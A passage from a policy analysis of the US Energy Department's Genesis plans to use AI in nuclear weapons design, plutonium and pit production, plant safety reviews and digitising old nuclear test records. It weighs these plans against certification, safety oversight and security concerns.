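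NNSA had also started work on the handoff from design to production. Seven months before the order, Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Unique Role in Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) described an effort to give all the sites common engineering tools and a continuous digital record, so that design changes would reach the plants sooner. The Genesis challenge is new in its scale and its closed loop.

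### Aires Tide, the first result

NNSA's first announced result from Genesis is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped vehicle 11 feet tall that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. NNSA (2026) unveiled it on 24 June and said the project had been 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. The three weapons laboratories built it with the Kansas City plant, so design and production agencies did work together on the project.

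Engineers connected an AI system to their simulation tools and gave it requirements, such as a structure that would hold the payload in place without letting it overheat. Sandia's project lead, Daniel Turner, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the AI ran the simulations, compared the results and produced several designs. Engineers normally set up and compare such designs by hand. The team then printed the body in less than six days, as seven nested pieces of nickel alloy. In May it dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet over Utah and recovered one.

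The comparison behind "seven times faster" is unclear. The laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, work that would normally take about two years, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*. That is about five times faster, so NNSA may have been comparing something else. The announcements also don't separate AI's contribution from that of 3D printing, which saved a great deal of time by itself. The five months began in October 2025, before the executive order, so Genesis took over a project already under way.

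The project shows that AI can shorten the early rounds of design for a complicated mechanical structure, and that engineers at several sites can build the result quickly. But Sandia calls the vehicle a concept demonstrator, "not for production". It contains no nuclear explosive, and nobody had to qualify it for the stockpile or make hundreds of identical copies. A drop from 32,000 feet also produces far less heat than a warhead's return from space.

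Turner said that getting the partners at different sites to share design files had been harder than the technology or the engineering. This is the problem that DOE's challenge describes, and the team had to overcome it before it could use AI across the sites.

### Certifying a design without a nuclear test

Before a warhead enters the stockpile, the laboratories must certify that it will work as the military requires. Beck told the Senate that the laboratory directors and the head of US Strategic Command had found the deployed stockpile safe and effective since testing stopped in 1992. At his confirmation hearing, he said there was no current technical need for nuclear tests, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 38*. But he was talking mainly about weapons the laboratories already know well, and a new design produced with AI is harder to certify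 without testing.

According to Williams, non-nuclear components make up the "overwhelming majority" of a warhead. Engineers can heat, shake and fly an AI-designed housing or battery until they trust it. An AI-designed nuclear explosive package is harder to trust, because detonating the complete package would break the moratorium on nuclear explosive testing.

Even there, AI need not affect the certification. If an agent suggests a design and scientists check it with full simulations and non-nuclear experiments, the evidence is the same as for a human designer's idea. The risk is greater when the AI's predictions become part of the evidence. A surrogate learns from simulations that scientists have checked against past nuclear tests. It can be very accurate for designs like those it learned from, but much less accurate for unfamiliar ones.

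An agent searching for the best design makes this worse. If the surrogate overestimates the performance of an unusual shape, the agent will tend to choose that shape. Rerunning the best candidates in the full simulation would catch many such mistakes, but not errors in the simulation itself. Old test data become less useful for finding those errors as a design departs further from anything the United States has exploded.

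DOE rightly asks for validated models that estimate their own uncertainty. Livermore's scientists treat this as a research problem, and the Vidya project's aims include machine learning from sparse data and models that people can validate and explain.

An AI-assisted warhead could therefore pass certification without a nuclear test if its nuclear parts stay close to tested designs. The B61-13 and the W80-5, both from older weapon families, follow that approach. The laboratories would have to rely much more on models to certify a truly new nuclear package, whether or not AI helped design it.

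### The argument over speed

Williams's case for speed begins with Russia and China. He told Congress that the United States faces two nuclear rivals of comparable strength for the first time, that Russia is developing "exotic, destabilizing weapons", and that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. A weapon that takes 15 years to build would come too late to counter a threat that appears in five. Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, argues that the ability to field "bespoke" nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from developing new ones, since they could not expect to keep an advantage for long. He calls this a "capabilities race" centred on science and manufacturing, not an arms race.

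He also separates designing weapons from using them. He writes that the decision to use them remains the president's alone, and that AI may support but never replace the people responsible. This addresses the fear that a machine could launch missiles, but not arms-control objections to faster production.

The main objection is that rivals, who can see what the United States can build but have to guess what it intends, may respond to American speed by hurrying too. Williams's own reasoning lends this some support. He presents Russian and Chinese programmes as the reason for NNSA to accelerate, and new American weapons could have the same effect in Moscow and Beijing. In the SW21 speech, he replies that the United States paused its modernisation after the Cold War and its rivals built up their forces anyway. That is a fair argument against expecting rivals to return American restraint, but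 it does not show that acceleration would make them hold back.

A second objection concerns the kind of weapon. Williams wants new ones that are "prompt, precise, and proportional", particularly for regional use. Supporters think an adversary is more likely to believe a threat to use a limited weapon than a threat to destroy cities. Opponents have long replied that a president might also be more willing to use such a weapon, and that the other side could not be sure a limited strike would stay limited. A system that produces tailored weapons in four or five years would leave less time to debate this before the weapons exist.

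Faster design could also put pressure on the testing moratorium. Each new nuclear package that departs from tested designs gives future officials another reason to ask for proof that it works. NNSA could reduce that risk by reserving the fastest schedules for weapons with nuclear parts it has already tested, and using AI mainly on the casings, electronics and production lines around them. The B61-13 was quick because so much of it came from earlier weapons, so this policy would lose little speed, though it would give up some of the novelty that Williams wants.

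## Weapon materials and plutonium

A new warhead design is of little use if the plants cannot make its materials. Number 12 on the February list, "Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence", covers those materials, though Scoles leaves it out of her seven. The Department of Energy wants to use AI to shorten the whole process, from a new formula to a part fit for a weapon. It also promises something much narrower, that AI agents will develop ways to purify plutonium in days instead of months. Some of that may be achievable, but NNSA's plutonium work is late mainly for other reasons.

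### Why qualification takes years

Qualification, the proof that a material or part is fit for use, is slow because a warhead may sit in storage for decades and must then survive a violent flight and work the first time. An adhesive that holds today might weaken after 20 years or slowly damage the metal beside it. Engineers artificially age samples to check for such problems. They also have to show that each factory batch matches the samples they tested. If the supplier or the factory changes, they may have to repeat much of this work.

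NNSA often must use new materials. It has abandoned some old processes as unsafe and has not used others for more than 30 years, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

One case in the same budget document shows how slow the work can be. In July 2017 a review team agreed unanimously that a new technology for making uranium parts had passed its test as a full-scale prototype in realistic conditions, but it also found risks to qualification that called for more tests. Engineers were still making demonstration parts in 2025, and for fiscal 2026 they planned to study how the parts age and whether they are compatible with other materials. Testing explains only part of those nine years, and the Tennessee building that will house the equipment is also late. Its official completion date is January 2032, so nobody could have used the technology for production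 much sooner.

### From simulation to approval file

DOE proposes a single workflow to take a material from simulation to manufacturing. It begins by using physics-based simulations on supercomputers to predict how candidate materials would behave and eliminate the poor ones. If engineers needed a lighter heat-resistant material for a casing, for instance, the simulations might narrow several thousand formulas to 50.

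Robotic laboratories would then make and test those 50. The computer models would use the results to improve their predictions and choose the next batch. In the factory, sensors would monitor production for anything unusual, and software would correct the process as it ran. At present, inspectors may not find a fault until the part is finished. Software would also collect the evidence into "risk-based qualification packages", files that concentrate on the most important failures. Several sites could use the same file to approve a material together.

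DOE wants a closed loop between warhead design and production, and all this would extend that loop to materials. DOE expects the sensors and corrections to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing". That is reasonable for a familiar material, because engineers can cut up fewer samples if the sensors show that a plant made a batch exactly as it made earlier, approved batches. But sensors record how a part was made, and engineers can predict little from that about how an unfamiliar material will behave after 30 years. The savings are therefore likely to be largest for known materials made in better ways, and smallest for the new materials that DOE hopes will "meet evolving military requirements".

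Automating the approval file could also remove a check, because an engineer who compiles the evidence by hand may notice a missing test or an odd result. Reviewers would need to see the failed tests and discarded data as well as the finished package. DOE says the pipeline would save time "without sacrificing safety or oversight", but it doesn't say who would check the software's selection of evidence.

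### The plutonium promise

In one sentence about plutonium, DOE says it wants agents that "invent and test new plutonium purification methods" and give scientists only the best options to review, compressing "a months-long development process into just days". This is probably the most specific technical promise in the 26 entries, since it names the material, the task and the time saved.

The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons decades ago, so the metal for new warheads comes from existing stocks, and NNSA has to purify it first. A better purification method could waste less plutonium or expose workers to less radiation.

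DOE doesn't say which months-long process it means, or whether the agents would test their ideas in simulations or on real plutonium. Software can compare thousands of options overnight, while staff working with the metal must use gloveboxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves), account for the material and deal with the waste. Robots could do some of this work, but NNSA would first have to install and approve them for use in a plutonium building.

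Even if the agents succeed, the saving applies only to developing a method. NNSA would still have to qualify the resulting metal, fit the equipment into a plant and approve the hazard controls. Scientists would also need to know how the agents ranked the options they rejected, because the fastest method may not be the safest. An agent that was good at this task would interest any country trying to build nuclear weapons, so NNSA would have to guard the agent as closely as its results.

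### What AI-run laboratories have achieved

Published results from civilian laboratories support the idea that AI can greatly speed up narrow searches. *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes how a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI models and robots to look for a better fuel-cell catalyst. In three months, the team explored more than 900 chemical combinations and ran about 3,500 tests. Their best catalyst delivered about nine times as much power per dollar as pure palladium.

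In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) at North Carolina State University measured a reaction continuously as its ingredients changed, instead of waiting for each experiment to finish. This gave them at least ten times as much data as earlier methods in the same time. A tenfold gain would turn three months into nine days, so "months to days" is possible where experiments are small, quick and easy to repeat, which plutonium experiments are not. The MIT search took three months even with robots.

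Speed can also hide mistakes. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. It attributed much of the error to the automated analysis, which had misidentified some of the products. Scientists who saw only an agent's best options could easily miss such an error.

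DOE is more cautious about its civilian work. In the entry on designing materials, it hopes to cut the time from discovery to product from "many years to decades" to between months and a few years. NNSA also needs a usable product. For the plutonium work, a computer could plausibly produce a shortlist of methods in "days", but anything that a plant could use is unlikely to be ready that soon.

### Pit targets and progress

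The plutonium goes into pits, the cores of warheads. The United States has not made pits regularly since 1989, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023). NNSA plans to make them in an existing plutonium building at Los Alamos and in one it is constructing at Savannah River. Congress wants 80 a year "as close to 2030 as possible", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). In April 2026 Williams added nearer-term goals for Los Alamos and requested $4.9 billion for pit production in fiscal 2027.

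| Target | Site | Date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 pits in total | Los Alamos | End of 2028 | Production had "just begun" in April |
| 30 a year | Los Alamos | December 2028 | NNSA was rearranging the equipment projects |
| More than 60 a year | Los Alamos | None given | Planned |
| At least 50 a year | Savannah River | Building due September 2035 or later | Under construction |
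| 80 a year | Both | As close to 2030 as possible | Depends on Los Alamos until Savannah River opens |

Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the words "just begun" at a House hearing, according to Salem (2026) in *EnergySec*. If Los Alamos had made almost no pits by then, it would have to average about 37 a year to reach 100 by the end of 2028. That is more than the rate of 30 a year that NNSA expects to reach only in December 2028. Even if Los Alamos made 60 a year, production would be 20 short of the goal of 80 a year until Savannah River opens.

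Outsiders cannot check progress because NNSA keeps the number of finished pits secret. The law required at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to say, citing classification. Wright's remark suggests that it had not. NNSA has also refused to release a study of pit production at the two sites, and the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico has sued to obtain it, according to *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study* (Horwath, 2026).

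NNSA (2021) first estimated that the Savannah River plant would cost $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion and open between 2032 and 2035. In October 2026 it set an official baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building, more than twice the top of that range, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). When GAO checked in April 2026, NNSA still had no estimate of the whole pit programme's lifetime cost, but it promised one for December.

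Critics doubt that new plutonium pits are needed urgently. *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) cites JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government. In 2006 JASON found that most pits should last at least 100 years. Those in the stockpile are now roughly 37 to 48 years old. JASON's latest study, from 2025, again found that the plutonium was ageing slowly and did not threaten the existing weapons. NNSA at first withheld the unclassified summary, then released three pages in August 2026.

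JASON nevertheless recommended restoring the ability to make pits, in case ageing causes trouble later. Its findings weaken the argument that old warheads need replacement pits soon, but how many pits the country should make for new warheads depends on how large and varied an arsenal the government wants. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would raise the long-term requirement to at least 180 a year by 2050. The Senate committee's version has no such provision, the Congressional Research Service reported in July.

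### What is holding up production

Government auditors attribute most of the delay to construction, staffing and equipment. Officials at Savannah River said they had trouble hiring qualified design engineers and that the contractor missed its targets and delivered design packages late, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026). NNSA's evaluators wrote that the contractor had "underperformed" on the project in fiscal 2025, according to an article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico. The plant will also need trained operators once it opens, and NNSA has approved construction of a centre where they can practise on copies of the equipment.

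At Los Alamos, the main problem is fitting new equipment into a working plutonium building. Several projects there are competing for workers, space and gloveboxes, which few companies are qualified to make. To reach 30 pits a year as fast as possible, NNSA has put the most important equipment first and moved more than 50 less critical items to a later project. Another project, to install equipment for analysing plutonium, is due to finish almost ten years later than NNSA once planned, partly because the agency paused it from 2016 to 2022.

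GAO does not list missing technology among the causes of delay in the pit projects. The main building at Savannah River and the later Los Alamos project together depend on 146 critical technologies. NNSA told GAO that all of them had reached at least the level of a full-scale prototype working in realistic conditions. The uranium technology reached that level in 2017 and still needed years of tests, so the rating doesn't prove that the materials work is finished. But it suggests that NNSA could use a new building and more gloveboxes sooner than a new purification method.

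The same is true of lithium, another weapon material. A planned processing plant in Tennessee could cost more than $6 billion, up from an early estimate of at most $1.5 billion. Officials blamed a poor initial design and mistaken planning assumptions, and Williams has ordered a redesign.

A new plutonium method could cause delay if it arrived after engineers had designed or ordered their equipment, because they would have to change the equipment and then qualify the result. NNSA would do better to save such a method for a later upgrade unless it fits the existing gloveboxes.

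The less striking parts of DOE's proposal could help sooner. If sensors catch faults early, Los Alamos could make more acceptable pits with the same equipment and staff, which matters when both are scarce. Shared qualification files could also save Savannah River from repeating Los Alamos's work. DOE sets no numerical goal for either improvement.

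## Safety reviews at weapons plants

Before workers at a weapons plant can start a new hazardous operation, the contractor that runs the plant has to show how it will keep them and the public safe. Number 25 on the Department of Energy's February list, "Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise", is about speeding up this safety work by having language models read the requirements, draft the analyses and write the work plans. The department later dropped the entry. It has also been rewriting the safety rules themselves, which has had more visible effects so far.

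### Who writes and approves a safety basis

A safety basis is the approved analysis of hazards and controls under which a nuclear facility may operate. The contractor writes it, and DOE's *General Statement of Safety Basis Policy* requires the contractor to analyse the facility, the work and the hazards, then identify the controls that protect workers, the public and the environment. In a room where people handle plutonium, the controls might include a limit on the amount of the metal and a ventilation system that must keep running.

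DOE officials review these documents and decide whether to approve them. The department also stations representatives at the facilities to watch daily operations, and it requires a readiness check before a contractor starts or restarts a more hazardous facility. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, generally has no such role at weapons plants. DOE therefore both sets the production goals and decides whether the work is safe enough.

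Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988. It is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at about 100 defence nuclear facilities on 10 sites, according to GAO (2025). The board can investigate problems and send the energy secretary formal recommendations, which the secretary must answer but may reject. It cannot order a contractor to stop work.

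### What the software would do

DOE calls the present safety review process "slow and fragmented", and the policies behind it "mostly well-intended" but unsuited to urgent weapons production. In its proposed system, language models would "digest safety-basis requirements" and draft the safety analyses and other documents, while AI agents would set up and run large batches of simulations. The system would keep producing new work plans as conditions at the plant changed, and would log every search, analysis and decision for auditors. DOE would need to build a trusted digital library of the rules, with a record of where each document came from, and find ways to test the software's output.

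DOE promises "expert oversight in critical operations", but it doesn't say whether an expert must check every draft. The software would help staff comply faster with existing rules. Despite its title, the entry doesn't propose repealing any particular rule.

### A new tool in a glovebox

Suppose engineers at a plutonium plant want to replace a hand tool in a glovebox with an electric one. The electric tool can give off sparks, which could ignite the cleaning cloths workers keep in the same box. In June 2026, a glovebox caught fire in the plutonium building at Los Alamos. It was the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). Most gloveboxes there lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require.

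The table shows roughly how the plant would handle the change. The right-hand column applies DOE's general description to this case.

| Step | Now | With the proposed software |
|---|---|---|
| Check the existing approval | Safety analysts read the safety basis to see whether it covers the electric tool | A model searches the safety basis and the rules, and drafts an answer |
| Analyse the hazard | Analysts work out how a fire could start and how much radioactive material could escape | Agents run many fire simulations, and a model drafts the analysis |
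| Choose controls | Analysts and operators agree on a control, such as removing the cloths before anyone switches on the tool | A model suggests controls, and experts accept or change them |
| Approve | DOE reviews any change to the safety basis | DOE does the same, with the software's log to consult |
| Start work | Supervisors write instructions, train workers and check the equipment | A model drafts the instructions, and people do the training and checks |

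If the model cited a nonexistent fire rule, the plant could easily catch the mistake by using ordinary software to check every citation against the library.

An AI model's mistake is harder to spot when it cites a real rule that doesn't apply than when it invents one. DOE's orders bind contractors through their contracts, and DOE's *Facility Safety* (2025) states that cancelling an order does not by itself release a contractor from it. A model could therefore quote a new order accurately when the plant still had to follow the old one. Checking the citation against the library would miss this error unless the library also recorded which version applied at each site.

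The most dangerous mistake would be an omission. If the draft never mentioned the cloths, reviewers would have no citation to check. The simulations might not help, because nothing would prompt the agents to include cloths in the model of the box. Someone who knows the room might notice the omission, but a reviewer might miss it because the document would read fluently and seem complete. The log would show what the software had searched, but this would probably help investigators after a fire more than reviewers before one. DOE's own review provides a second chance to catch the omission, but is less likely to catch it if its reviewers rely on the same software.

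### How much time it could save

DOE gives no baseline for its target of "over 50%", which covers only planning and documentation. If a change took 12 months and five of those went to that work, halving that time would save two and a half months, or about a fifth of the total. Engineers would also need time to check the drafts, and DOE doesn't say whether it counts that time.

NNSA's chief information officer, Jamie Wolff, said in January 2026 that AI was already reducing routine paperwork, according to Wilden's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform*. But Wilden gives no figures for the time saved or the mistakes made.

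Civilian reactor licensing is the closest comparison, since it also involves long safety documents that an official must approve. DOE aims to speed up reactor schedules twofold, but that goal covers far more than licensing paperwork. Meeting it would not show how much time AI had saved on a licence application or how many errors it had introduced.

A fair test would have two teams prepare the same safety analysis, one with the software and one without. Independent experts would then count the hazards each team missed, and each team's total hours would include all the time spent on checking. DOE says it will develop tests for the software's output but sets no maximum error rate.

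DOE also removed some rules in December 2024 that might have helped. It took the requirements for safety software out of its quality-assurance order and stopped requiring nuclear facilities to follow an industry standard for quality assurance. The board warned the next month that this could make safety controls less reliable and leave DOE's field offices with more to check, according to its later letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright (DNFSB, 2026).

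### Whether red tape protects workers

DOE argues that slow rules can themselves "compromise safety", which is plausible. If a plant needs two years to get approval for better fire suppression, its workers must rely on the old equipment until then. Analysts who spend their days copying requirements between documents also have less time to visit the rooms they write about.

The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore added that officials often wrote rules in response to a particular incident and then found them hard to remove. Thom Mason of Los Alamos warned that the current reforms would last only if the laboratories improved their performance while protecting workers and the public. Otherwise, he said, a later administration could bring the old rules back.

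Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, replies that many of those incidents were serious accidents or safety failures, and that the resulting rules made the sites safer. It says more than 3,100 former Livermore employees have filed claims for illnesses they blame on radiation and toxic chemicals at work. The claims indicate how hazardous the work can be, but they don't show that every rule is still useful. When a rule was written because of an accident, there is good reason to find out what it prevents before removing it.

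A more specific objection to the software is that it could lead to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer and check it less carefully. Production pressure could make this worse. Salem reported that Williams wants a "culture of urgency", and an analyst with more drafts to approve in the same time will examine each one less closely.

The effect on safety therefore depends heavily on how DOE uses the time it saves. Plants could become safer if analysts spent it inspecting equipment and talking to operators, or less safe if managers cut the number of analysts or used the time to approve more work. DOE lists lower costs and faster delivery of parts among the benefits, but not more inspections.

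Some hazards are also unlikely to appear in the documents a model would read. In October 2025 the board reported on how contractors check the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe while workers assemble or dismantle them at the Pantex plant. The board began its investigation after workers made allegations, and it identified 19 opportunities for improvement.

### Which rules changed in 2025 and 2026

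DOE is reviewing roughly 80 internal orders under an initiative called Project Velocity, which it outlined in an October 2025 memo, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). The main changes at weapons sites, under this and other efforts, were:

| Date | Change | Effect or status |
|---|---|---|
| January and April 2025 | NNSA revised its rules on explosives and on evaluating work with nuclear explosives | It adopted most of the board staff's suggestions |
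| December 2025 | NNSA cancelled its directives on headquarters reviews of nuclear safety oversight | The agency had carried out such reviews every two years for nearly two decades |
| January 2026 | Wright approved dropping the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" | The board was still waiting for drafts of the revised regulation in July |
| May 2026 | DOE issued a rule adding expiry dates to several regulations | Those regulations lapse unless DOE renews them |
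| By mid-2026 | NNSA approved permanent exemptions from safety-basis requirements for a secure area and a project at Pantex | The agency refused to give the board its technical reviews |
| August 2026 | DOE issued new orders on facility safety, daily operations and start-up checks | Officials must decide on requests for exemptions from the facility-safety and start-up orders within 14 days |

DOE had revised or cancelled about 58 directives across the department by 13 August. Berkeley Lab (2026), one of DOE's science laboratories, told its staff that the aim was to remove duplicate work without compromising safety.

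Not all of these changes loosen the rules, and the two revisions from early 2025 seem to have improved them. The 14-day limit is harder to judge. It applies only once a request is substantially complete, and officials can still refuse the request. But they may not have enough time to study a complicated case.

The Pantex exemptions are more serious because they affect the safety basis. NNSA may extend that approach to plutonium pits. In August 2025 its acting administrator set up a team to speed up pit production, whose assigned areas included "reducing safety basis requirements". DOE has also stopped making progress on a new order on the safety basis that it had promised the board. The draft already included many of the board's suggestions.

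Tri-Valley CAREs objects most strongly to the expiry dates. Rules expire unless DOE renews them on time, and the group fears that a missed deadline could end whistleblower protections or rules on nuclear accident response.

### A safety board with one member

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has lacked a quorum since January 2025. When its acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left that October, Patricia Lee became the only member of the five-seat board, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Without a quorum, the board cannot issue formal recommendations or hold hearings. Its staff still carry out reviews, but board officials told GAO that DOE might take the staff's technical letters less seriously.

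On 10 March 2026, two senior officials, one from NNSA and one from DOE's cleanup office, told the department's field offices not to give the board draft safety standards or records of internal deliberations. They told staff to refer requests they were unsure about to headquarters. The officials argued that the board's authority covers only rules already in force and generally excludes the safety of the weapons themselves.

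In an April letter, DNFSB (2026) replied that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. It accepts that it does not oversee weapon design. The board has the stronger case on drafts. DOE tried similar limits in 2018, and Congress responded by amending the law. The amended law bars the board from publishing deliberative information that DOE gives it, which would make little sense if DOE could withhold all such information.

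By July the board was calling its access problems "the most significant in its history". DNFSB (2026) told Congress that DOE had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. The board had also been unable to finish reviewing Pantex's electrical testers, which help prevent stray electricity from reaching a nuclear explosive. NNSA had paused its cooperation while it considered whether the subject was within the board's authority.

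That month the board stopped publishing many of its routine safety reports, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). In November it still lacked full access to the Nevada site, Neugeboren reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026).

DOE's own overseers are also under strain. DNFSB (2026) noted in another letter that the department furloughed most of NNSA's federal staff during the funding lapse at the start of fiscal 2026, while contractors continued nuclear operations. For fiscal 2027, NNSA requested 35 percent more for weapons activities but only 10 percent more for the federal staff who oversee them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

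The board's engineers would be well placed to test whether AI-drafted safety documents miss hazards, but they would need to see the software's drafts and logs as well as the finished analysis. In March, NNSA stopped sending the board weekly reports from its Y-12 plant in Tennessee, saying they contained "deliberative or pre-decisional" information. It could refuse to share the software's logs for the same reason.

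## Old test records and new weapons experiments

As long as the United States does not explode warheads, its scientists must assess them using records of past explosions and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In two challenges on the February list, DOE wants AI to make the old records usable (number 21, "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research") and to get more out of the new experiments (number 22, "Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities"). Both challenges affect the strength of the case for resuming nuclear tests, which Trump has threatened to do since October 2025.

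### What the archive holds

The records cover more than eight decades of classified experiments and weapons tests, along with unclassified nuclear research. Much of this material exists only as written notes, printed reports and photographs that nobody has scanned or properly labelled, according to the Department of Energy, and some of it is deteriorating.

One of the largest collections is the National Security Research Center, the classified library at Los Alamos. It has tens of millions of items, including the patent application for the Fat Man bomb and J. Robert Oppenheimer's office chair (Snead, 2026, *Archives for the future*). Livermore has led a separate effort to save films of nuclear tests. About 10,000 of these films exist.

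New experiments cannot replace the test records. In an exploding warhead, many physical processes affect one another within a tiny fraction of a second. Scientists can study most of them separately in a laboratory, but only a nuclear explosion shows them working together in a complete weapon. When programmers change a simulation code, they can use it to simulate an old test and check whether the result still matches the record. The United States has such records only from its 1,054 nuclear tests, and it is not conducting new ones.

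Los Alamos has also lost most of the people who created its records, says Jennifer Roos, a technical project lead there, in *Fetching for knowledge* (Bartman, 2026). Without their help, a reading in a notebook may be useless, because researchers may not know which instrument produced it or whether the instrument was working properly that day.

### From paper to simulation

Besides scanning paper records, DOE wants its software to turn them into "simulation-ready datasets", meaning files that a physics code can use directly.

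Suppose a box contains drawings of a metal case, photographs of it and a report on the test in which it was used. Staff would first decide whether the box was valuable enough to process early. Character-recognition software would then read the text, and other AI models would pick out the measurements and interpret the pictures. The system would infer the case's three-dimensional shape from the flat drawings, divide it into the small cells that a simulation needs, and link this three-dimensional model to the test result. A scientist could then simulate the test and compare the simulated result with the real one.

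The shape is likely to be the hardest part to reconstruct. A drawing shows what the designers ordered, which may differ slightly from what the machinists made. If the software relied on the drawing and missed a later inspection report, the simulation would start from the wrong shape. Scientists might then mistakenly adjust a sound physics model to compensate. Each reconstructed shape therefore needs a record of its source documents and an estimate of its possible error. DOE calls for quality checks and lasting labels for the data but sets no accuracy target.

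### What earlier projects achieved

By March 2017, Livermore had scanned 4,200 of the test films and the government had declassified about 750, according to Common Dreams (2017). The laboratory had just put 64 on YouTube. Greg Spriggs, the physicist in charge, wanted to extract measurements that future weapons scientists could use to check their codes. He also hoped the films would discourage anyone from using nuclear weapons.

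Scanning and declassification are separate bottlenecks. The team had scanned 42 percent of the films, but fewer than a fifth of those scanned were open to the public. Faster scanning does little for outside researchers if officials still have to review each item before release. DOE says its archive would "enhance transparency and accountability", but most of that benefit would stay within the government unless declassification also speeds up.

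In 2021 Los Alamos National Laboratory planned an AI system to search its classified library after a six-month trial on unclassified material. A tool called Terrier now lets researchers search more than two million documents on the laboratory's classified network. The documents come from several formerly separate collections, including records from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado plant that made most of the country's plutonium pits.

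Terrier relies on a knowledge graph, a map of weapons terms and the connections between them. The team began building it by interviewing experts, which was slow. Older character-recognition tools also misread many documents, so the index pointed people to the wrong ones. In the past two years the team has rescanned documents with better tools and used large language models to write summaries and pick out keywords, which experts can review. When a researcher asks a question in ordinary language, Terrier now returns results from the relevant documents rather than a general reply, so the researcher can check the original.

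Tiffany Clendenin, who manages Terrier, told Bartman that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the laboratory's records by hand. DOE expects its new system to cut manual cataloguing to a tenth, which would still leave 200 years of work at this one laboratory, or a decade for 20 people. With that much work left, DOE's plan to start with the most valuable records is important.

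Scanning is getting faster. Snead reports that a new machine at the Los Alamos library saved 36 hours of staff time on six boxes in a pilot project. The library expects it to do the work of eight to ten ordinary paper scanners once staff have adjusted its settings. Genesis would build on tools that already work for finding documents, but reconstructing old devices and matching them to test results is a much larger step.

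### The danger of one searchable archive

Scattered and badly labelled records are hard to use and hard to steal. A spy inside a laboratory would once have needed to know which vault to visit and which boxes to open, but a good search tool could find the right documents in seconds. It could also combine facts that reveal little separately but a great deal together.

Officials can be mistaken when they trust someone with a security clearance. The Los Alamos library's own collection, for example, includes the technical notebook of the Soviet spy Oscar Seborer.

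A researcher is supposed to have both clearance and a "need to know", a work-related reason to see a particular file. Terrier's developers found this rule hard to build into their system, though Bartman reports that they succeeded. DOE's central archive would face the same problem across several classification levels, and probably across several sites with different practices.

The search index needs the same restrictions as the documents. If the software has taken keywords or a summary from a forbidden document, a search could reveal the secret even if the document itself is blocked.

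Training a model directly on the whole archive would be riskier still. A search tool can check a user's permissions before it retrieves a document, but a trained model mixes what it has learned from all its documents, and nobody could reliably remove the parts that a particular user shouldn't know. It would be safer for DOE to use models that look up documents for each question, as Terrier does, and to let only a small group use any model trained on the most sensitive files.

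A central archive does improve security in one way, because it can record every search and alert guards when someone suddenly downloads thousands of files. That is difficult to do with paper in filing cabinets. Whether the archive is safer overall depends on how promptly someone examines those records and whether the system limits bulk copying. DOE asks for access controls throughout, but its one-page entry doesn't discuss the danger of combining the files.

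### Experiments without a nuclear explosion

The other challenge concerns the places where NNSA produces new evidence. Three of the main ones study different parts of the problem:

| Facility or experiment | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT), Los Alamos | Giant X-ray machines film mock weapon materials as they implode | Any nuclear reaction, and the behaviour of real plutonium |
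| Subcritical experiments, Nevada | Chemical explosives compress real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction | The nuclear explosion itself |
| National Ignition Facility, Livermore | Lasers compress a tiny fuel capsule until atoms fuse | The size and arrangement of a real weapon |

Unlike ordinary laboratories, the ignition facility can produce the extreme temperatures and pressures at which matter releases most of the energy in a nuclear detonation. In April 2025 it set a record by releasing 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, according to testimony by Williams. The fusion energy released was only about as much as in two kilograms of TNT. The experiment can test the physics of fusion but can't show whether a complete warhead will work.

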